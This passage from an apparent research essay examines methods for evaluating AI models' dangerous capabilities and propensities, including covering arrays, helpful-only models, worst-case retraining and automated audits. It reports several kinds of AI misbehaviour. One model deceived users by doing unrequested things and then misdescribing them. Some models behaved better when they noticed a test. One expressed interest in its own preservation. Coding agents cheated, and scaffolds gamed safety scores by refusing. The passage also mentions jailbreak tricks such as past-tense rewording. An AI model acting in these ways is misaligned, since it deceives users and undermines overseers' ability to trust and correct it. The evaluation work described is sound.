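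This is harder with an AI model. If evaluators start each run afresh, nothing carries over, so running two arrays in a row only repeats the same tests. The series would have to run in one long session, or in a product that remembers earlier sessions. Evaluators can set the order of a user's requests but not the order in which the model uses its tools. They could record the orders of tool use and measure how many the tests happened to cover, but they could not force the missing ones.

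### Outcomes that do not repeat

A covering array ensures that a dangerous combination will occur in some test, but this helps only if the combination produces the dangerous outcome in that test. In Wan and Wang's experiment, about 90% of the two Qwen models' failures recurred when rerun, and fewer than 1% of the comparable correct answers became wrong. But those models gave short answers and always chose the most likely next word.

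Results can vary more for agents that take several steps. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a tool and tested it on questions that require combining several facts. The model scored 0.284 out of 1 with one random seed and averaged 0.233 over ten.

If a combination produces the bad outcome in only 20% of runs, one test will probably miss it, and it takes 14 tests of that combination to have a 95% chance of seeing the outcome at least once. Mathematicians have studied arrays that include each combination several times, for example in *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022). The simplest method is to run the whole array 14 times, which would take at least 1,120 tests instead of 80 for pairs, and 336,000 instead of 24,000 for six-way combinations. A better design could need fewer tests, because combinations of factors with few options already repeat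 within a single array. In an array of 80 tests, each pair of tool settings would appear about 20 times.

### People who look for rare combinations

The interaction rule describes faults that people ran into by accident, so its percentages are a poor guide to what an attacker might find. About seven of the NASA reports (2%) needed more than three conditions, which is too few to matter much for the reliability of a data system. But if one of seven unusual setups let somebody build a weapon, it would not matter that the other 322 problems were simple.

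An attack may also depend on an interaction between far more than six factors. A long prompt that gets past a model's safety training might depend on dozens of word choices, each of which could count as a factor. But putting a request in the past tense has also worked, and that is a single change. Nobody seems to have counted how many conditions a typical attack on a language model needs, so the NASA figures can't show whether attacks resemble accidental bugs in this respect.

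Many small advantages can add up to a dangerous capability even if none of them interact. Suppose eight choices, such as better tools and a larger budget, each add 10 points to a hacking score that starts at zero, and the model becomes dangerous at 75. Only the configuration with all eight is dangerous, so this is an eight-way interaction if results are recorded only as dangerous or not. Twelve tests can cover every combination of settings for any three choices without including that configuration. But an evaluator could use the scores from those tests to work out that each choice adds 10 points, and then predict the total of 80. Evaluators should therefore record scores as well as passes and failures.

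Some evidence suggests that scores can behave this way. Liu tested all 32 subsets of five scaffold components, including planning, memory and tools. For Llama 3.1 8B on the fact-combining questions, adding up one fixed effect per component explained 91.6% of the variance in average scores. Including an effect for every pair of components made predictions for left-out subsets worse. However, the ten pair effects are hard to estimate from only 32 averages even if they are real, and Liu also saw tentative signs of a three-way effect. A regular pattern can also hold within one model while scaffold effects differ between models, as they did in Gringras's experiment.

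### The data that would settle it

No one appears to have published fault data for language models comparable to the device recalls and NASA reports, though collecting them would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a recorded case in which a model did something dangerous and change one factor back to an ordinary value. If the model still behaved dangerously over several runs, they would keep the ordinary value; otherwise, they would restore the original one. They would then repeat this with the other factors. When no remaining factor could be changed back without stopping the behavior, the number of factors left would be the number of conditions needed to produce it.

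Several hundred such cases would give a distribution like the one for NASA. Researchers should count cases from ordinary use separately from those that attackers found. If both groups rarely needed more than three or four conditions, a covering array that found no failures would be strong evidence about the factors it included. If a sizeable share of the attacks needed ten conditions, no practical array could offer much assurance against misuse.

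Recorded cases would omit any that nobody had found, so researchers would also need to test a dangerous capability on complete grids like Wan and Wang's. At The Decoder's prices for AISI's hacking simulation, running all 2,187 combinations of seven three-valued factors five times each would cost about $13,000 with the cheapest model and $930,000 with the most expensive. Researchers could then draw covering arrays of each strength from the grid and count how many dangerous configurations each array would have found.

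## Is it enough to test only the strongest setup?

Covering arrays spread a limited number of tests across the configuration space. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often build the most powerful setup they can instead. If the model still fails, they conclude that it would fail in any weaker setup.

### The shortcut as a proof

One configuration *includes* another if it has all of the other's tools, at least as large a token budget, and the same values for everything else. With a browser and a debugger, there are four toolsets:

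```
           browser + debugger
            /              \
     browser only      debugger only
            \              /
              neither tool
```

Each toolset includes all the toolsets you can reach from it by following the lines down. The two in the middle can't be ranked, because each has a tool the other lacks.

Let P(c) be the chance that the model completes a certain task in configuration c. The *monotonicity assumption* is that adding tools, compute or effort never lowers what a model can do:

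if d includes c, then P(d) ≥ P(c)

One configuration *dominates* another if it can do everything the other can. A list of tools and settings shows whether one configuration includes another, but dominance depends on how the model performs. Evaluators who infer dominance from the list are relying on the monotonicity assumption.

If the assumption holds, no weaker setup succeeds more often than the strongest one. So if the strongest setup succeeds less than 10% of the time, every weaker setup does too. Thirty failures in thirty runs of the strongest setup are enough for 95% confidence in that limit, and the weaker setups don't need to be run.

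For the imaginary model with 12.6 billion configurations, the proof would let testers use one toolset instead of 1,048,576 and only the largest of the six compute budgets. That leaves 10 × 5 × 8 × 5 = 2,000 configurations. Running each once at $85 would cost $170,000, and no covering array offers a comparable guarantee at that price.

The argument can break in three places:

- There may be no single top. Prompts and scaffolds have no natural order, and the best scaffold for one model can be a poor one for another. Evaluators then have to test every configuration that nothing else includes, which is why 2,000 remain in the example instead of one.
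- The ordering may be wrong, because some additions make a model worse.
- The evaluators' top may lie below what a user can build. A state programme, for instance, may have tools and training data that no evaluator has.

The proof also works only if the strongest setup fails. If it succeeds, the weaker ones may or may not be dangerous, and evaluators have to test them to find out.

### Models without refusal training

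Developers most often use the shortcut to deal with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. They test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests. A user who jailbreaks the released model should get no more help than the helpful-only version gives. If the helpful-only version can't do the harmful task being tested, evaluators don't need to search through all the possible jailbreaks.

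Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, though it called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". If the judgment is right, Fable 5 shouldn't cross the threshold either. Anthropic also found that the helpful-only version of the later Claude Opus 5 was well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign by itself.

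The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice, follows the same reasoning. It calls for evaluation teams to have access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, and for elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could do. This practice was far from universal in late 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation for one model each. Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned helpful-only versions, Google DeepMind reported other methods, and the remaining five mentioned no elicitation methods.

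The code also applies dominance between models. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on any relevant benchmark than a model that has already passed a full assessment, apart from negligible or harmless differences. A model is exempt from the code's security requirements if it is less capable than a model anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

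A helpful-only version of a model is not always stronger than the ordinary version. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on predicting how mutations would affect a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On two other biology tests, the helpful-only version did slightly better. The gaps are small and may be noise, but extra training can also reduce a model's abilities. OpenAI reported the higher score on the protein test, which is sensible because either version might be more capable.

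When the ordinary model refuses to answer, OpenAI counts the refusal as a correct answer. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the expert baseline of 80%. The model might have got some of the refused questions wrong, so the adjusted score is probably too high, but in a safety test that is better than a score that is too low.

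### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

The most thorough published attempt to build the strongest setup used gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone could retrain the model, so testing only the released version would have shown little about its risks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make it as dangerous as they could before release, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

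They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch. First, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its general ability. Then they trained two specialized versions. They trained one to use a web browser on biology problems, with data that included laboratory protocols containing errors inserted by another model. They trained the other on 264 hacking puzzles, with a command line and a browser.

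The biology training helped substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained one beat the human experts. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. The hacking training hardly helped. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and in simulated networks every version scored zero unless it received hints.

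Wallace and colleagues also tried spending more compute. Having several copies of the model vote on biology answers brought no improvement. On the hacking puzzles, neither training on successful examples nor letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps added more than four percentage points. They estimated that solving 75% of the professional set through repeated attempts would take 367 tries per puzzle.

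To judge the risk, they compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" risk level. The retrained gpt-oss scored lower on every internal biology test except one, where it was a point ahead, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 at hacking. This is another dominance argument. If o3 is below the "High" level and gpt-oss is weaker than o3, then gpt-oss is below that level too. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

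Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why somebody else might get further:

- Their training data were limited. The hacking set, for example, contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.
- They used simple scaffolds and basic tools, although other researchers had improved results with scaffolds that keep track of progress and delegate subtasks.
- They did not restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

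They also note that most of the tests were harmless stand-ins, and that some of the results were noisy.

The study's simple scaffolds seem to be its most serious limitation for hacking. Most of the failures in hacking came from poor time management, trouble using tools and giving up too soon, rather than from ignorance of security. A better scaffold might reduce those problems. The study is good evidence that a few million dollars of retraining with OpenAI's methods would not have made gpt-oss much better at hacking, but weaker evidence about what a team that specialised in scaffolds could do with the model.

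### Tools that get in the way

The monotonicity assumption does not always hold for tools, because adding one can make a model perform worse. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly with no tools, but only 63.5% when they had access to one related but useless tool, such as a service that looks up current astronomical data.

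| Model | No tool | Useless tool available | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Flash-Lite seldom used the tool but still lost three-quarters of its answers. It could identify an anemometer without tools, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. The tool seems to have led it to treat weather as its only task. These models are no longer the best available, and two of the six hardly changed, so newer models may do better. But ability alone doesn't prevent the problem, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about a third of its answers and the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost almost none.

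Several useful tools can also interfere with each other. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* defines *tool-space interference* as a loss of effectiveness when tools or agents that are reasonable on their own are combined. In its example, a team of AI agents can already reach the code-sharing site GitHub through a web browser and a command line, and a dedicated GitHub tool adds a third way. If one agent switches to a different version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old version, and the agents may work against each other.

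Microsoft's researchers examined 1,470 servers to see how common the conditions for interference are. The servers offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models. Most offered four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. OpenAI allowed developers at most 128 tools at a time and suggested fewer than 20. The researchers also found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The name "search" appeared on 32 servers. Some software reports an error when two tools have the same name.

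The tools' outputs varied even more. A typical tool returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5 could take in at once. One call to such a tool could leave a model unable to continue its task.

The survey shows how easily tools could interfere but doesn't measure how often they do. Microsoft cites a finding that large toolsets can lower some models' performance by up to 85%, but did not measure such losses itself. *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that the success rates of several models fell as it added irrelevant tools. OpenAI's limit was 128 tools, so the configuration at the top of the diagram, with all 256 tools from the largest server, could not run there.

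Even a relevant tool can make a model perform worse. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) found that when questions contained distracting material, models could do better reasoning without tools than with them. The paper separates a tool's effect into the benefit of the computation, the harm from a different style of prompt, and the harm from following the rules for calling tools. A calculator makes a model worse at arithmetic it can already do if the two harms together exceed the benefit.

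### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More compute can also make a model less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant material such as statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits they had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. In its reasoning, it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers.

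In a second version of the experiment, the researchers collected five answers to each question without asking for any particular length of reasoning, then ranked the answers by how long the reasoning was. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the answers with the shortest reasoning to 30% for those with the longest. This is weaker evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes, because a model may reason for longer after it has already gone wrong. The decline for Opus 4 is more convincing because it also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves.

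These tasks are not typical, because Gema and colleagues designed them to find failures. The same models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer, and OpenAI's o3 did better with a larger budget when the distraction was computer code. More compute will probably still help on difficult tasks such as hacking, where McFadyen and colleagues found that most models were still improving at the token limit. But it does not help on every task, so evaluators who run only the largest budget may miss a model's best performance.

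### Users who can drop a harmful tool

A defender of testing only the strongest setup can reply that none of this matters for misuse. If the weather tool confuses the model, a skilled attacker will switch it off, or could instruct the model about the tool's scope. Paturi and colleagues found that one sentence of such instructions recovered most of the lost answers, including 41 of the 76 percentage points that Flash-Lite had lost.

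This reply can be made exact. Let S be the set of tools a user owns, and let P(R) be the model's chance of success with just the tools in R. A user who is free to leave tools out can achieve

C(S) = the largest P(R) for any subset R of S

Adding another tool can't lower C, the capability under free choice, because every subset of tools that was available before is still available. This is true by definition, however the tools interact.

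Testing the full toolset no longer measures C. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time with neither tool, 50% with the browser, 60% with the debugger and 40% with both, because it wastes time switching between them. Then C is 60%, but an evaluator who tests only the full toolset measures 40%. The definition makes the proof work, but to be sure of finding C, the evaluator has to find the best subset. With 20 tools, that again means testing 1,048,576 subsets, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

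Attackers also have to search for the strongest setup, so evaluators only need to search at least as well as attackers would. That may be feasible when a task obviously calls for two or three tools. It is harder with a large catalogue, because even 100 tools have about 10³⁰ subsets. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) tests ways to cut a list of 100 tools down to a minimal set, including near-duplicates, tools that are useful only later in a task, and tools that look relevant but do the wrong thing. Software that hides irrelevant tools could do much of the narrowing, but the result then depends on how good that software is, and evaluators again have to compare scaffolds.

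Free choice also requires someone who can tell which choice worked, which is usually easier in hacking than in biology. A novice following a laboratory protocol may not know whether the answer from short reasoning or the one from long reasoning is right. For that person, a larger budget could make the model less useful, and C would overstate the danger.

So the reply is right about what skilled attackers can do, but testing only the full toolset is still not enough. At the least, evaluators should also test the model with no tools and with a few small sets chosen for the task, then report the highest score. That score would be a closer lower bound on C.

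### Tendencies have no strongest setup

Testing only the strongest setup fails for propensities even without interference, because no setup counts as the strongest. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a very cautious model that takes the $10 and a reckless one that tries for the $500 both make a mistake. The researchers' equation reduces to the ordinary capability curve only when there is no upper limit on how much of the tendency is acceptable.

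Their curve does suggest a partial substitute. Because it has a single hump, the chance of good behaviour across any range of the tendency is lowest at one of the two ends. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes using prompts to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3. If the model behaved well on a task at both −3 and +3, it should also behave well in between, so two tests would replace testing the whole range.

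But this works for only one tendency at a time. With ten tendencies, even if the ten curves simply multiply together, evaluators would have to test all 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of extremes. They would also need to know where each ordinary setup puts the model on each scale, which is hard to guess because the same scaffold can make one model more sycophantic and another less so. A tendency that appears only in response to a particular trigger doesn't follow such a curve.

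The additions that make a setup "strong" can change a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer, while other models showed different patterns. Paturi and colleagues cite research in which adding tools led to more policy violations even though the prompts stayed the same. A test with every tool and the largest budget therefore shows how the model tends to behave in that setup, but the model may behave worse in simpler ones.

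Removing refusal training is even less suitable here. It helps evaluators learn what a model could do for an attacker, but refusing is one of the tendencies that a propensity evaluation measures, and a helpful-only model can't show how often the released model refuses.

### How large a safety margin?

Evaluators can rarely prove that their strongest setup is as strong as anyone else's. OpenAI calls its capability results for Astra a lower bound and says that other prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't cross the threshold for novel weapons, but says that poor elicitation may have affected one of the automated tests.

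The usual remedy is to leave some room:

best score found + margin < score at which the model becomes dangerous

*Safety Cases* (2024) argues that a model's failure on capability tests is a conservative basis for calling it safe only if developers can show a large margin, because later improvements such as better scaffolds may add capability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) likewise suggests setting thresholds conservatively in case the elicitation was inadequate. It also says developers should document the elicitation and have independent reviewers check the records. The European Commission text requires a margin that allows for inadequate elicitation, capability improvements after the assessment, and people getting around the safeguards, but it doesn't give a number for that margin.

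Other industries do have numerical safety margins. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) mentions a safety factor of four or more for fasteners on critical structures. Engineers can justify such a factor because they can test fasteners to breaking point and measure the working load and the breaking load in the same units. Neither is true of a hacking benchmark. Nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to a real catastrophe, and a score of 10% is not a quarter as dangerous as a score of 40%.

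Even percentage points are an awkward unit for a margin. Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart on the harder GAIA questions, and a margin of that size would not have covered GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows. The odds of success may be a better measure because, in the standard model of test-taking, a given increase in ability multiplies the odds on a task by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. But the odds rose about fourfold for Opus 4.7 and about 47-fold for GPT-4 Turbo, so a margin based on one case would be very different from a margin based on the other.

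A track record would be a better justification. For each past model, evaluators could compare the best score they found before release with the best score anyone later achieved on the same tasks. Suppose they had measured this gap for 19 models. If the next model were no different in kind, its gap would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest of the 20, so a margin equal to the largest past gap would be enough about 95% of the time. For 99%, they would need 99 past models.

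Nobody seems to have published such a record. Barnett and Thiergart warn, when discussing forecasting, that models may become dangerous within a few generations, which would leave little time to build one. Gaps measured on older models might also be too small for newer ones, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could make better use of large budgets. Still, even a dozen measured gaps would be a better basis for a margin than a round number.

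Margins also have to cover the time between tests. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers set them in months or in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. If scores on a test have been rising by 3 points a month and the next test is in six months, evaluators need a margin of 18 points for progress, plus whatever they allow for poor elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart object that this assumes early warning signs will appear before the dangerous capability, when the two could arrive together.

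In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its post describing its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, explains that these levels trigger an assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Where a large margin is impractical, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* recommends more frequent inspections and additional controls. For AI, this would mean testing again whenever the tools or the model change.

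For some capabilities, there is no longer room for a safety margin. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Because the strongest setup succeeded, its result doesn't show whether weaker ones would too. Evaluators now have to find out which combinations of safeguards, tools and budgets still let an attacker through, and they can't do that by testing only the strongest setup.

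## Can adaptive search find what a fixed set of tests misses?

A *fixed test suite* consists of tests that evaluators choose before they see any results. Benchmarks and covering arrays are fixed suites. An *adaptive search* uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Random sampling is a useful baseline for both approaches because it needs no theory about where failures lie.

After n clean random runs, evaluators can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.03%. A product that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail nearly 3,000 times a day. An event with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in those runs at all:

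1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

Chen, Leung and Mak point out that random testing takes 1/p tests on average to reach its first failure. For this event, that means a million tests, which would cost $85 million at $85 per run.

### Spreading the tests out

Random tests can cluster by chance. In *stratified sampling*, testers divide the possible runs into groups, such as one for each scaffold, and sample from every group. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size and the model always fails in one of them. Ten random tests miss that group 35% of the time, but one test per group always finds the failure. If failures are equally common in every group, stratifying makes no difference.

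*A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) describes a proof about stratified sampling, in which testers divide the possible inputs into groups and test each group in proportion to its size. However they draw the groups, this method is at least as likely to find a failure as random testing. No other way of dividing the tests among the groups has this guarantee. Evaluators who run most of their tests on dangerous chemistry may have good reasons to, but they are relying on a judgment about where the failures are.

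*Adaptive random testing* spreads tests out without fixed groups. It relies on the observation that in many programs, inputs that cause failures lie close together. If a test passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be far away. The original version works like this:

1. Run one random test.
2. Generate several random candidates for the next test.
3. For each candidate, measure the distance to the nearest test already run.
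4. Run the candidate with the largest distance, then return to step 2.

In *Adaptive Random Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009) report results for 12 numerical programs with planted errors. In most cases, the method needed 30% to 50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. To measure how far apart two non-numerical inputs are, they suggest counting the categories in which the inputs differ. Evaluators could do the same with configurations, so that two setups that differ only in scaffold and budget would be two steps apart.

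Distance is harder to define for text. In *Evaluating LLM prompts using Adaptive Random Testing*, the blogger khaledea measures it by counting the edits needed to turn one string into another, and uses this measure to find a string in which a model miscounts the letter "r". The example includes no comparison with random testing. Edit distance would be a poor guide to refusals, because changing a request to the past tense takes few edits but can change whether the model refuses.

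Other researchers doubt that the method is worthwhile even for ordinary software. *Adaptive random testing: an illusion of effectiveness?* found it only slightly better than random testing at finding a failure with a small, fixed number of tests, and found that choosing the tests took far too long. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* shows more generally that even the most effective systematic method is less efficient than random testing once it spends more than a certain amount of time on each test. For AI agents, the small benefit is a more serious problem than the time spent choosing tests, because comparing a few thousand configurations costs almost nothing next to an $85 run.

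### The twofold limit

In *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, Chen and Merkel (2008) worked out the most that any method of this kind could gain. They imagined a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the region where a program fails, but not its location.

Suppose the region fills one hundredth of the input space. This tester can lay out a grid of 100 tests, spaced so that exactly one must land in the region. Whatever order the tester runs them in, the failing test comes about halfway through on average, at test 50.5. Random testing takes 100 tests on average, because it sometimes tests the same area again. Without information about the region's location, no strategy can do better than halve the number of tests that random testing needs. Adaptive random testing already comes close to this limit with much less information than this tester has, so better ways of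 spreading tests out could improve on it only slightly.

Even the best possible spread of tests would take about 500,000 tests on average to find an event with a probability of one in a million. To do much better, evaluators need clues about where to look. These can come from the failures of other models. In Wan and Wang's experiment with damaged images and questions, tests ordered by where other models had failed found far more of the vulnerable questions than covering arrays of the same size. Adaptive search uses another source, the results of earlier tests on the same model.

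### One step of Bayesian optimisation

*Bayesian optimisation* uses the scores so far to predict the score of every untested setup and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. It then runs a setup whose predicted score is promising, uncertain or both.

A hacking test might have three factors that can be on or off: a debugger, a browser and a large token budget. Before testing, the evaluators expected each setup to score about 25, give or take 20. They assume that similar setups get similar scores, with the correlation between two setups' scores halving for each factor that differs. They have run two setups. The model scored 10 with everything off and 40 with only the debugger on.

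For this example, the standard formulas reduce to

prediction = 25 + 0.5ᵈ × (nearest score − 25)

uncertainty = 20 × √(1 − 0.25ᵈ)

where d is the number of factors that separate a setup from the nearest tested one. A simple rule is to run the setup with the highest sum of prediction and uncertainty.

| Untested setup | Prediction | Uncertainty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugger and browser | 32.5 | 17.3 | 49.8 |
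| Debugger and large budget | 32.5 | 17.3 | 49.8 |
| All three | 28.8 | 19.4 | 48.1 |
| Browser and large budget | 21.3 | 19.4 | 40.6 |
| Browser only | 17.5 | 17.3 | 34.8 |
| Large budget only | 17.5 | 17.3 | 34.8 |

Two setups tie for first, so the evaluators pick one, for example the debugger and browser. If that setup scores 60, the prediction for all three together rises to 42.5 and its sum to 59.8, so the evaluators test all three next. Under a rule that favors exploration more by counting uncertainty twice, they would have tested all three together first.

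With eight setups, it would be easier to run them all. The method becomes useful when there are thousands, or when a factor such as the token budget can take any value. But it works only if scores rise as the tests get closer to the dangerous setup. If a model behaves normally unless the prompt contains one particular phrase, every test without the phrase gets the same score. Those scores can't guide the choice of the next test, so the search does no better than spreading the tests out.

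### Evolving scaffolds

Scaffolds are software, so they are hard to describe as a list of on/off factors. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, searched for them by imitating evolution. They started with seven human-written scaffolds and scored each on a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark. In every generation, the program grouped scaffolds with similar code and kept those in each group with the best trade-offs between the two scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote ten new scaffolds, each by altering one survivor or combining two.

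In "blue" mode, the search looked for scaffolds that were both capable and safe. After 20 generations, the best ones improved safety scores by 79.4% on average across three runs. Rosser and Foerster found that some scaffolds could score well simply by refusing to answer, and they excluded these when choosing the best. One such scaffold gave safe responses 95.2% of the time but scored 49.6% on a separate test of helpfulness, compared with over 85% for the original scaffolds.

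In "red" mode, the search rewarded both unsafe responses and reading comprehension. After ten generations, the worst scaffold gave unsafe responses 81.6% of the time. The worst of the seven starting scaffolds had already reached 76.8%, and the margins of error overlap. Testing only those seven would therefore have revealed almost as much as the search, which wrote about 100 more.

Rosser and Foerster suggest that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, but this result is only weak evidence of this. One of the starting scaffolds gave unsafe responses 46% of the time in this experiment and 82% in the blue one, so the measurements may not be very stable. Rosser and Foerster also describe their populations as small and their improvements as marginal. A longer search might have found much worse scaffolds.

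### AI models that audit other models

An AI model can also run the search. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models. The *auditor* gets a seed, which is a short description of a situation, such as a user who seems to be having a manic episode. It invents the details, plays the user and simulates any tools for the *target*, the model under test. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A *judge* scores the transcript at the end. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has over 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and audits last up to 30 turns by default.

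Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 seeds. Two auditors each ran every seed once, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it when questioned.

The main weakness of these audits is that they can seem unrealistic, and a model that notices it is being tested may behave better than usual. Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor, which lowered signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But the changes also made opportunities to misbehave come later and among more mundane material. Some models seem to have missed these opportunities, so a better score can mean that the model didn't notice the chance to misbehave.

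Anthropic handed Petri to an independent nonprofit in May 2026 and released version 3.0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). An add-on called Dish can now run the target with the scaffold and system prompt it has in real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested a similar idea by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but how often models cheated on coding tasks didn't change significantly. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from recorded coding sessions with real users and lets the auditor take over for several turns.

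In *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, independent researchers used Petri 3.0 to look for sabotage by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They ran each of 16 scenarios five times with ordinary seeds and five times with detailed "blueprints" of the simulated workplace. None of the 160 audits contained clear sabotage, though several looked suspicious at first. In one of these, Gemini left out a test result that would have triggered a safety threshold, but its instructions allowed this and it disclosed the omission.

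The 3/n rule would put the sabotage rate below 2%, but it does not apply here. The researchers chose the scenarios, so they are not a random sample of Gemini's work, and repeats of one scenario resemble each other. Even if the 16 scenarios were a random sample, the upper limit on the rate could be as high as 17% if repeats added no new information. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) notes the same problem in its own 1,500 Petri audits, whose scores cluster by the 15 types of failure they cover.

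### What a clean search means

Like any other form of testing, a search can prove that a failure exists but can't prove that there are none. If it finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the searcher may have been too weak.

*ANCHOR* (2026) shows how much an audit's results depend on the searcher. On a combined measure of harm and risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 when Petri audited it and 82.1 when ANCHOR did. ANCHOR uses a specially trained auditor and works with real coding agents that carry out real actions, whereas Petri simulated the tools. Haiku 4.5 still scored only 12.9 when Petri was given the same tasks and a stronger auditor. An evaluator who had only Petri could have concluded that the model was fairly hard to misuse.

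Researchers can test how well a search tool works by planting behaviours for it to find. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test of a second Anthropic tool, which measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour. The tool uses AI models to analyse a description of the behaviour, generate scenarios that might bring it out, run them with the target model and score the results. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten different quirks, one each, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful. Bloom clearly distinguished nine of these models from ordinary ones. The exception was the model told to promote itself, because the ordinary model did so about as often.

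This is good evidence that Bloom can detect such quirks when given a description of them, but an evaluator searching for unknown problems has no description to start from. The results also depended heavily on which model ran the scenarios. The cheerful model scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one on a 10-point scale when Claude Opus 4.1 ran them, but about 1 point higher when GPT-5 did.

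### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Random tests contain more information than a count of passes and failures. For example, a model might refuse the same request 999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small sample of requests to predict the highest in a much larger one.

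If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

−log p(n) = C · n⁻ᵇ

where C and b are constants. Suppose the one-in-10 request has a probability of 10⁻⁸, the one-in-100 request 10⁻⁴ and the one-in-1,000 request 10⁻². The exponent halves each time n grows tenfold. If this continues, the one-in-10,000 request will have a probability of 10⁻¹, or 10%, and the one-in-100,000 request about 32%. A developer could learn from 1,000 requests, nearly all of which the model handled safely, that a large release would probably include a request that often works.

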